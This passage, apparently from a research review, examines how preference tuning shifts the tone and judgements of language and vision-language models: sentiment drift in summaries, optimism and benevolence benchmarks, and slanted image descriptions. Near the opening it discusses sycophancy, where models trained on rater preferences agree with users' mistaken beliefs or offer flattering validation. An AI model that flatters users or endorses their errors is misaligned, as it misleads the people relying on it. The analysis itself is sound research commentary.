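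A preference for positive tone may explain part of the measured preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues produced the two sets of replies by instructing the same model first to support the user's view and then to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that the supportive replies may have scored well partly because of their "encouraging" style, and they didn't control for sentiment.

Tone also has no obvious equivalent of a false belief. It is a mistake to agree that muscle turns into fat, but a nervous learner driver may need an encouraging reply.

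Users' ratings might be especially prone to these biases. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Users who rate their own conversations always do both. They are also the ones a warm reply comforts or flatters, so training on their ratings could plausibly make replies warmer too, though the study tested neither idea.

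### Raters under strain

Hired raters' emotions could affect the reward too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Some data workers spend long hours with violent or abusive material. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels wouldn't cancel out the shift.

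In one of their examples, raters make 20% of their choices under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, they now split 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, that would shift a model from an even split between the two replies to about 77% to 23%.

This differs from sycophancy because the supportive reply needn't endorse anything the user believes. It also differs from general cheerfulness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the effect mainly when users write about distress, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all when they ask for neutral information. They also predict that raters will prefer unconditional support more strongly as they see more distressing material, and that affected models will offer more reassurance relative to practical advice.

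No one has yet tested any of the proposal's five predictions. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe text, and it is unclear how often raters who compare replies work under similar conditions. Testing the link between exposure and preferences would require companies' records of individual raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, including those from just before and just after preference tuning with DPO. The pilot could show whether this tuning makes replies to distressed users more validating. But GPT-4o judged the newly generated preference pairs for Tülu 3, so any change might reflect GPT-4o's biases, and the pilot couldn't show that strained human raters caused it.

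## Summaries that become neutral

Preference tuning can also weaken both happy and unhappy emotion in text. The most direct evidence comes from *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, which found that RLHF and DPO both flattened the tone of summaries, an effect it calls "sentiment drift". Anthropic has reported a related change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose internal signs of cheerfulness and spite both weakened after training.

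Llama 2's book reviews also became more alike in sentiment, but toward praise, whereas the summaries apparently converged on neutral sentiment. The researchers attribute the summaries' neutrality to the KL penalty, but this doesn't fit what the penalty does.

### Before and after tuning

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They kept only source texts with a clearly positive or negative tone, then trained the models further with RLHF or DPO at three values of $\beta$. A sentiment classifier scored the summaries, and the researchers calculated the variance of the scores across the dataset:

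| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.210 | – |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| RLHF | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| RLHF | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The paper reports a reduction of 30–40% for RLHF and 25–30% for DPO, although its figures cover a wider range. DPO had a smaller effect than RLHF at the same $\beta$.

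This is the before-and-after comparison that the book-review study lacked. But neutral summaries and uniformly very positive ones can have the same variance, and the paper doesn't report average sentiment, which would help tell them apart.

The evidence for neutrality therefore comes from human ratings. Three people rated 50 pairs of summaries for expressiveness, and the average was 3.4 for summaries from before RLHF and 2.1 for those from after it. Their agreement was fairly good (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample is small, and the size of the drop is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state the rating scale. Still, the ratings suggest that the summaries became neutral rather than uniformly cheerful.

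An earlier paper by the same team, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), reports the same trend with different numbers. One table gives the variance after RLHF as 0.51 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, while another gives 0.121 for RLHF. The paper defines variance as the spread of sentiment within a text, so a summary that was furious throughout would score low.

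That paper covers eight languages. Variance was 25% lower in the English summaries than in their sources, and 38% lower in the Hungarian ones. But shortening a text can remove emotion even without RLHF, and the researchers used machine translation to create the texts in other languages.

### The case against the KL penalty

To find the cause, the researchers split the training loss into the reward, the KL penalty, and a clipping term that limits how much one update can change the model. They estimated how much each term raised or lowered the probability of emotional words. They made this estimate at 50 points on a straight line between the model's parameters before and after reinforcement learning, and combined the results.

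*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* attributes about 82% of the downward pressure on emotional words to the KL penalty, but the 82% in its table is the share of the KL term's own effects on these words that were negative. The corresponding shares were 58% for the reward and 75% for clipping. These percentages don't show how much of the total suppression came from each term. Krasitskii and colleagues give that breakdown in the earlier paper, where the KL penalty's share is 62%.

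The larger problem is that the variance of the summaries fell further below the reference model's 0.210 as $\beta$ rose, under both RLHF and DPO. A higher $\beta$ should instead keep the model closer to the reference model.

A simple example shows what the formula for the optimum would normally predict. Suppose the reference model writes 30% positive, 40% neutral and 30% negative summaries, with sentiment scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the reward model scores neutral summaries 0.1 points higher than the others. The table compares the share of the original variance that would remain with the share in the RLHF experiment:

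| $\beta$ | Variance remaining in the example | Variance remaining in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 35% |

The researchers argue that the penalty suppresses rare words, many of which carry emotion. But the penalty compares a word's probability with its probability under the reference model, so a rare word incurs no penalty just for being rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a single token $y_t$, where $y_{<t}$ is the text before it:

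$$\beta\big(\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the word "devastating" a 1% probability and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training raises the probability to 2%, the penalty is about 0.07. If training lowers it to 0.5%, the penalty is about −0.07, a small bonus for using the word. The KL term therefore discourages emotional words only when they have become more common than in the reference model, so it shouldn't make the summaries less emotional than they were at the start.

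Variance can fall as $\beta$ rises. A reward model might usually score neutral summaries higher than emotional ones, but give its highest scores to a few emotional ones. At a low $\beta$, the model would mostly write those few emotional summaries. At a higher $\beta$, it would write more neutral summaries, and at a very high $\beta$ it would return to the reference model's mix. But the reward would then cause the flattening, because if every summary got the same score, the optimum would be the reference model at every $\beta$. The variance should also climb back towards 0.210 at some higher $\beta$.

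*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* doesn't resolve the contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that the reward model may contribute to the neutral tone, but they don't report a run without a KL penalty, which would have been a useful check.

*SuperHF* (2023) does include such a run, for a related training method. Without the penalty, the model's replies became very similar to one another, but with a strong penalty they stayed about as varied as the base model's. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that a small Gemma model's replies were more varied when $\beta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.075.

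However, researchers have also seen a higher $\beta$ reduce the variety of summaries of Reddit posts, and they did not establish why. All these experiments measured variety in general, and a model can vary its wording without changing its tone.

### A weaker penalty for emotional words

The Mexican team's remedy is to reduce the KL penalty only on words that a word list or classifier identifies as emotional. For these words, $\beta$ becomes $\beta(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

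With $\beta$ at 0.1, a $\gamma$ of 0.3 raised the sentiment variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 raised it to 0.167. These increases restored 42% and 52% of the variance lost in RLHF. The paper reports "drift reductions" of 18% and 22% without explaining the calculation. The average human rating of expressiveness rose from 2.1 to 2.9. Overlap with human-written summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.3 at the higher $\gamma$.

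Relaxing the penalty brought some emotion back, which seems to support the researchers' explanation. But relaxing it could also have let the model use more of the emotional words that the reward model happened to score highly.

Treating emotional words separately may not be necessary. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 halves the penalty on emotional words only. Halving the penalty on every word, by setting $\beta$ to 0.05, gave a higher variance (0.184) and almost the same ROUGE-L score (36.2). On these figures, a developer who wanted more expressive summaries could simply lower $\beta$.

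### Training without emotional examples

Text may also be flat because preference tuning often selects from replies the model has written itself. If none of them is very emotional, training cannot favour an emotional one.

In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) tested this with a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it for replies with a particular valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), each on a scale from −1 to 1. The model wrote several candidates, and they then used DPO to train it to favour those closer to the target.

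After this training, the tone of the replies shifted in the requested direction, but not far enough. For each one-point increase in the requested valence, the measured valence rose by only 0.26 points. For arousal, the increase was 0.13 points. Requests for the most positive tone possible produced an average valence of about 0.19.

The candidates were already bland. Even the most extreme candidate for each prompt was, on average, only about 0.22 from neutral valence. When Kim and Khalid requested extreme emotions more often, the response to valence rose from 0.26 to 0.33. It reached 0.40 when they also sampled more candidates with greater randomness.

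This could explain why preference tuning fails to make a bland model expressive. It doesn't explain why the summaries became less expressive than the reference model's, because that model could already produce more emotional summaries.

### Claude's restrained emotions

Anthropic looked for changes in emotion inside a model rather than in its text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave each emotion an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with it. Artificially strengthening a vector could change the model's behaviour, but the researchers stress that this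 doesn't imply the model feels anything.

They then gave the base model and the finished assistant the same prompts, many of them emotionally charged. Just before each reply began, they measured how closely the model's activity matched each vector. A higher number means a closer match:

| Emotion | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 |
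| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Thankful | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Cheerful | 0.014 | −0.010 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift towards lower valence and arousal. Gloom increased and cheerfulness decreased, but serenity and thankfulness also increased, and spite fell more than any other emotion. This pattern is closer to restraint than to general unhappiness. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90).

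The replies changed too. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the finished assistant disagreed and said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The researchers suggest that training may have moved the assistant away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

The comparison covers everything Anthropic did between the base model and the finished assistant, so RLHF may not be responsible for the changes. It also assumes that the vectors, taken from the finished model, mean the same thing in the base model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. At three model sizes, it found that tuning did not significantly change how well models' main emotional dimensions matched people's ratings of valence and arousal. But *Extracting and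 Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of tuning on emotion vectors varied between model families, so the changes in Claude may not be typical.

The vectors might also partly reflect vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of word vectors, which ignore context, can reproduce much of the evidence that a model represents emotions. A fall in the "cheerful" vector could therefore partly mean that the model was less likely to use words that often appear near "cheerful".

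### Why the task might matter

A summary reports what a source says, so the model doesn't need its own opinion. Raters probably look for the main points and may see strong language as inaccurate or a waste of space, so neutral phrasing is safer. A book review, however, requires a verdict, and raters may prefer an appreciative one to a harsh one. Training on these preferences could therefore make summaries neutral and reviews positive.

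A conversation also includes a user to reassure. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often gave softened or optimistic replies to negative prompts, but almost never gave negative replies to neutral or positive ones. There is less reason to offer comfort in a summary of a stranger's complaint.

The difference between tasks doesn't always hold. OLMo 3's short stories also became more neutral, and Claude became more restrained in conversation. What developers reward may matter as much as the task.

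The choice of measurement could also explain some of the apparent difference. Suppose 70 of 100 posts have a sentiment score of −0.6 and the other 30 score 0.6. If the summaries halve every score, the variance falls by 75%, but the average rises from −0.24 to −0.12. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the summaries were more positive than the posts, even though the happy posts had lost as much of their emotion as the unhappy ones.

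A direct test would compare one model immediately before and after RLHF by having both versions summarize readers' reviews of a set of books and then write their own reviews. If RLHF's effect depends on the task, the summaries should become more neutral after RLHF, while the model's own reviews should become more positive.

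## Optimism and benevolence in models' judgements

A model's predictions can be too optimistic even when its language is neutral, as with the hotel assistant that overestimated how many unhappy guests would return. If preference tuning changes models' judgements as well as their tone, tuned models might overestimate the chance of success or how kind people are.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) reports that 14 of 16 models were optimistic, and that post-training (all the training after the base model) raised optimism in one model family and lowered it in another. But its measure shows whether a model's estimates add up to more than 100%, which isn't the same as optimism. The evidence for a small tilt towards kindness is better. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models answered surveys in the role of real people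 and chose slightly kinder or more socially approved answers than those people had.

### Separate estimates of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about topics such as exams, small businesses, exercise habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar. The researchers asked models for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the student passes, and in a separate prompt for the chance that the student doesn't pass. A consistent model's two answers should add up to 100.

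The researchers asked each question five to ten times and left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals to judge. They then calculated what they call the skew, where $s^+$ is the estimate for success and $s^-$ is the estimate for failure:

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

A positive skew is interpreted as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. The average skew was positive for 14 models, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. It was negative only for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% admission rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

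To see what post-training does, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their tuned versions. These are seven of the pairs:

| Model | Usable answers from base model | Base skew | Tuned skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | at least 91% | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | at least 91% | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | at least 91% | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | at least 91% | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
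| Llama-3.1-70B | 58–63% | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | at least 91% | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11% | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Two of the Llama base models often failed to answer in the required format, but Cho and Koshiyama say this was unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure. The Mistral base model gave so few usable answers that its comparison means little.

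The paper gives the probability of such consistent results arising by chance as 1 in 32 for Qwen and 1 in 16 for Llama. Those figures count only the direction observed in each family. Counting consistent results in either direction doubles them to 1 in 16 and 1 in 8. Models in the same family also have similar training, so the pairs aren't independent tests.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the tuned models had gone through several kinds of training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more.

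### What the skew measures

Removing the brackets from the formula shows the problem:

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

Swapping a model's estimates for success and failure doesn't change its skew. A model that gives success a 70% chance and failure a 45% chance has a skew of +15, and so does a model that gives success 45% and failure 70%. Both count as optimistic under the formula, although the second rates failure as more likely than success.

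The paper's examples don't fit its labels either. It opens with a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, a skew of −15, which would count as pessimistic under the formula. In another example, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this response pessimistic because its skew is −8.

The separate averages are more informative about direction. The paper gives them for six tuned models, from a pilot with five runs per question:

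| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Difference | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 all have a positive skew, but on average they rated failure as more likely than success. Pro 3.1's estimates favoured failure more than Sonnet 4.6's did, yet Cho and Koshiyama call Pro 3.1 optimistic and Sonnet 4.6 pessimistic. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's skew comes from inflating both estimates, "not directional optimism", but still count it among the 14 optimistic models.

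Even a model that clearly favoured success wouldn't necessarily be biased, because the scenarios have no known outcomes and success might be more likely in most of them. The researchers also didn't ask people the same questions, which would have provided a baseline.

The paper doesn't report separate averages for the eleven pairs. Gemma-2-2b's two estimates added up to about 82 before tuning and 136 after, but the increase could have come from higher estimates for success, failure or both. The results show that post-training can greatly change how models assign probabilities, but not that it made any of these models more hopeful.

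The same problem affects a smaller test in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six had a negative skew, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. Llama 3.3's skew was about −70, so its ratings for the two options added up to about 30. It seems to have recommended neither option strongly.

### Why estimates might not add up to 100

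A model could get a positive skew simply by favouring certain numbers. Suppose it believes an outcome has probability $p$, but its answer is pulled towards a habitual number $m$:

$$s = (1-w)\,p + w\,m$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. If the model believes the chances of success and failure add up to 100, the skew is $2w(m-50)$, which depends only on the habit and not on the belief $p$. With $m = 60$ and $w = 0.5$, the skew is +10 whether the model expects success or failure. A model that ignored the scenarios and always answered 60 would have a skew of +20, higher than that of any of the 16 models.

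*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) proposes a similar pull to explain why GPT and Llama models broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do when estimating the chances of weather and political events. In the simplest version of the explanation, estimates are pulled towards 50%. The estimates that an event will and won't happen still add up to 100%, but estimates for three possible outcomes add up to more than 100%. If each outcome has a one-in-three chance and a model moves its estimates halfway to 50%, the total is 125%.

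*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model called Jev. When the researchers asked about each of three possible labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 159 of 160 items. Its estimates for a label and its opposite were more consistent.

Inconsistent estimates are also common for claims that don't involve success or failure. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models to estimate the probability of general claims and their negations, such as whether left-handed people have slightly higher IQs. The two estimates should total 100%, but on average the total was off by more than 15 points for 64% of pairs. The study doesn't report whether the totals were usually too high or too low, so it can't fully explain the positive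 skews.

Models can also favour a particular answer regardless of its meaning. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five tuned models English questions about legal texts. The models answered "no" more often when asked whether they agreed with a statement than when given a neutral choice between two options. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite.

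OptimismBench could test for such habits by adding events that are neither good nor bad, such as the next bus being red. If the skew were just as large for these events, optimism wouldn't be needed to explain it.

### Research proposals with known weaknesses

Optimism is easier to measure on material that experts have already judged. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. Twelve models judged whether each proposal's methods were sound. On average, they approved 74% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated poorly.

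Those reviewers had seen the full papers, so they might have noticed problems that weren't visible in the proposals. To check this, the researchers asked machine-learning experts to judge 327 proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals the experts considered unsound.

Ho and colleagues compared only one base model with its tuned version, and tuning made almost no difference. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B rejected 19.0% of the weak proposals, and the tuned version rejected 19.2%. Both approved about 93% of the strong ones. This model was probably already lenient before post-training.

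The wording of the prompt mattered much more. When Ho and colleagues told the twelve models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, approvals of weak proposals fell from 74% to 20%, but approvals of strong proposals also fell, from 92% to 36%. The models' leniency may therefore partly reflect how they interpret the standard for approval.

Models could also notice a weakness and give it too little weight. One proposal claimed that a method would save computing time but included no measurements of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and approved the proposal anyway. Its assessment included criticism, so a sentiment score might not have shown that the verdict was too generous.

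### Answering as survey respondents

In the benevolence study, Li and colleagues selected 406 questions from three large social surveys and an international study of decisions about risk. They gave each model the demographic profile of a real respondent, asked it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with the respondent's own.

The researchers ranked each question's options from least to most benevolent. If a question has $N$ options, the bias is the difference between the average positions of the model's and people's answers, divided by $N$:

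$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\bar{k}_{\text{model}} - \bar{k}_{\text{people}}}{N}$$

The human baseline is therefore zero. The study's text refers to 18 models, but its table lists 23. Averaging all 23 gives these results:

| Category | Average bias | Shift on a four-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 0.068 | 0.27 options |
| Social desirability | 0.062 | 0.25 options |
| Fairness optimism | 0.012 | 0.05 options |
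| Prosociality | 0.011 | 0.04 options |
| Benevolent interpretation | 0.005 | 0.02 options |
| Emotional softening | 0.004 | 0.01 options |

The overall average was 0.027, equivalent to about one in nine simulated respondents choosing an answer one step kinder on a four-option question. The models' answers differed most clearly from people's on questions about avoiding harm and presenting oneself well. All 23 models scored above the human baseline for social desirability, and 22 did for harm aversion.

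Emotional softening seems closest to a gentler tone, but it barely shifted overall. It was slightly below the human baseline in 13 of the 23 models.

The study compares base and tuned models only in the Qwen2.5 family. Tuning increased the average bias at four of the five sizes tested and slightly reduced it at the other. This suggests that post-training contributes to the bias, but the comparison couldn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

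The direction of the bias was stable. When the researchers translated the questions into Chinese and retested three models, every category stayed on the same side of the human baseline. Making the models' choices more random hardly changed the average.

The bias depended more on how the researchers asked. It was largest when models answered as themselves, smaller when they played a respondent and smallest when they predicted the respondent's choice. Letting models reason before answering also reduced the bias in the three models tested.

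What people say about themselves in surveys may differ from what they do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predicted about 10,000 choices that people had made in multi-round games involving bargaining, persuasion and cooperation. They compared 120 base models with their tuned versions. The base model's predictions followed people's choices more closely in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

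Tuned models predicted choices better in one-round games and between lotteries. The researchers suggest that tuning moves predictions towards how people are supposed to behave, which works less well once players retaliate and return favours. These findings fit with the benevolence study, but they don't show that tuned models expect too much kindness. The researchers measured accuracy by correlation, which would stay the same if a model overestimated every chance of cooperation by ten percentage points.

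### Playing unkind people

Li and colleagues also rewrote the respondents' profiles to make them antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. Three models gave less benevolent answers in some categories, including emotional softening. But for social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, their answers never fell below the average for real people. A simulated survey could therefore leave out many of the less kind people in a population, even if the researcher asked for them.

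The researchers attribute this limit to post-training, but they didn't report the same test on base models.

Models have similar trouble playing selfish or villainous characters in fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters and used language models to score how well each performance matched the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed and selfish characters, so the difficulty isn't limited to villains.

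Yi and colleagues found that models playing villains often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression, so the failed portrayals weren't necessarily too cheerful. An angry speech could get a very negative sentiment score and still be a poor portrayal of a charming liar.

### Correcting the survey answers

To correct the bias, Li and colleagues asked each question again with a neutral profile that said only "You are a survey respondent." They treated the resulting answer as the model's default preference and reduced its influence:

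$$p_{\text{corrected}}(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{profile}}(a)}{p_{\text{neutral}}(a)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p_{\text{profile}}(a)$ is the probability that the model chooses answer $a$ when playing the respondent, and $p_{\text{neutral}}(a)$ is the probability with the neutral profile. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $Z$ makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a model gives the kinder of two answers a 60% chance when playing a particular person and a 70% chance with the neutral profile, the corrected chance is about 50% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 39% at $\alpha = 1$.

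In Qwen3-32B, an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human baseline. At an $\alpha$ of 1, several fell below it. The method doesn't require retraining, but it requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which some companies don't provide.

Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult without human answers to compare with. A model's default answer may be kind because most people would give that answer, and a strong correction would then remove accurate knowledge along with the bias.

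Asking models to reconsider was less effective. When the researchers asked whether an answer reflected the person's background or the model's own preference, three models made their answers less benevolent, but a bias remained.

### How judgements relate to tone

None of these studies scored the tone of the models' writing. The survey questions were multiple-choice, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that benevolence might appear differently in free-form answers, for example through wording or avoiding a topic. A model that showed no emotional softening in multiple-choice answers might still soften bad news in a written reply.

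Results from one test also don't predict those from another. Post-training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's skew in OptimismBench but raised its benevolence bias in the survey study. Neither result shows whether the tuned model writes more cheerfully than the base model, as Llama-2-chat did in its book reviews.

OptimismBench's existing data could help researchers compare models' judgements with their tone, because each estimate comes with a sentence or two of reasons. Researchers could score the sentiment of those reasons for each pair of base and tuned models, then compare the scores with the separate estimates for success and failure. If post-training made the reasons sound more positive while the estimates stayed the same, it would have changed the model's tone without making its judgements more optimistic.

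## Vision-language models describing images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also be too positive. Some have described hostile protests as friendly or called a littered street calm. In most of these cases, the model misread negative material as positive.

The evidence on whether RLHF causes excess positivity is weaker for image descriptions than for text. No published study appears to have compared the sentiment of one model's image descriptions immediately before and after preference tuning, so it is not known whether RLHF makes them too positive.

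### How a language model receives an image

A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, a language model and a small connector between them. The encoder converts a picture into lists of numbers. The connector, which may be a single layer, converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes a reply one token at a time, as it would after a text prompt. A positive bias could come from the language model, from the training examples that pair images with text, or from preference tuning on images.

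Some vision-language models use an existing language model unchanged. An early example is MiniGPT-4, which da Silva, Harrison and colleagues (2025) tested in *Multimodal LLMs see sentiment*. Its developers trained only the connector. The language model was a version of Vicuna, the chat model whose book reviews were far more positive than those of the base Llama 2. Any tendency toward cheerful wording in that version would carry over to MiniGPT-4's image descriptions.

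Most developers also train the language model on images. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) describes two stages. Developers first use large numbers of images with captions, then visual instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and replies about images. The second stage minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the next token of the example reply and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the example's exact words. If the examples often call street scenes "calm" or "inviting", the model will learn to do so too. After the first stage alone, models mostly write short descriptive phrases and show little language bias, which is a reliance on habits of language instead of the image. Such habits can therefore appear before any preference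 tuning.

In preference tuning with images, each example contains an image, a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Another AI model often supplies the preferences. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) reports that such data contains biases of style and length, and that models such as the openly available LLaVA family tend to answer "Yes" to yes-or-no questions. This tendency differs from cheerfulness, but it could lead a model to approve a harmful image when a user asks whether the image is safe. Training on preference data that the researchers created with GPT-4o reduced the tendency to answer "Yes".

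Researchers could separate these possible causes by scoring a model's descriptions after each stage of training. LLaVA-RLHF would be a good candidate. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) describes it as the first attempt to apply RLHF to LLaVA, with the aim of making the model more helpful and less likely to invent details.

*VISTA* (2026) reports sentiment before and after training, but the training was supervised fine-tuning on small, deliberately hostile datasets about particular subjects, such as Boeing. The share of negative answers about these subjects rose from 7% to 85% for LLaVA-1.5, from 5% to 71% for InternVL2 and from 6% to 56% for Qwen2-VL. Before the training, LLaVA-1.5 responded to an image of a Boeing factory by calling the company a major aerospace corporation. Afterward, it wrote about crashes and cost-cutting.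 Its answers about other subjects kept their tone, so fine-tuning can slant a model's descriptions of only one subject.

### Protest photographs

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, found this kind of slant in models it hadn't trained. It reported that several vision-language models described every anti-LGBTQ+ protest in its tests as supporting LGBTQ+ people. One model labelled all LGBTQ+-related protests across Europe as supportive. Another labelled footage of Iranian government forces violently suppressing women's rights protests as "supporting women's rights", so a search for crackdowns found nothing.

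GDELT didn't name the models or say how many images it used. The tests probably date from 2023, because GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments* (2024), a short post from February 2024, refers to an examination of image descriptions the year before. The models are therefore several generations old.

The GDELT Project's post *The Limitations Of Multimodal Large Language Models* reproduces one unnamed model's answers about a handful of images. One image shows a French rally against same-sex marriage, with a sign calling for one father and one mother. The model transcribed and translated the sign, yet described "a cheering happy protest" in support of same-sex marriage. In another attempt, it wrote that the sign suggested opposition, but that the crowd was probably protesting against restrictions on same-sex marriage. Some of its answers added rainbow flags that weren't in the picture.

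Other answers from the same model don't fit a general positive tilt. It described the people crowding around a plane at Kabul airport in 2021 as desperate and afraid. It mistook another anti-LGBTQ+ rally, where a Russian flag was visible, for a protest against the invasion of Ukraine, and wrote about war crimes.

The model was also unreliable in general. The GDELT Project asked it seven times to describe one image from Russian television, and four answers described a wheat field or a cat on a windowsill, neither of which was in the picture. In a separate GDELT test on the emotional meaning of images, GPT-4 invented details far less often than a second model but still misunderstood many images.

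GDELT blames the errors on debiasing, developers' efforts to stop models from producing prejudiced content, including through RLHF. It says several models answered correctly at first and became less accurate as debiasing continued. It doubts that the cause was a shortage of hostile protests in the training data, because anti-LGBTQ+ rallies often receive more coverage than supportive ones in its own collection of news images.

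This explanation is only a hypothesis. GDELT couldn't inspect the models' training, and developers usually change many things between versions. The training images may also differ from those in GDELT's collection. In the post with the French rally, GDELT considers it equally possible that most of the LGBTQ+ protests in the training data were supportive. *VISTA* makes the debiasing hypothesis more plausible by showing that training can slant descriptions of a single subject, but it doesn't show that this happened to GDELT's models. Even if this did happen, the models would have learned to avoid hostile interpretations of certain groups, which is different from learning to prefer happy text.

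GDELT recommends that developers separate detection from generation. Developers have good reasons to stop a public chatbot from writing hateful text, but a model that filters images still needs to recognize hatred.

### Recognizing emotions in images

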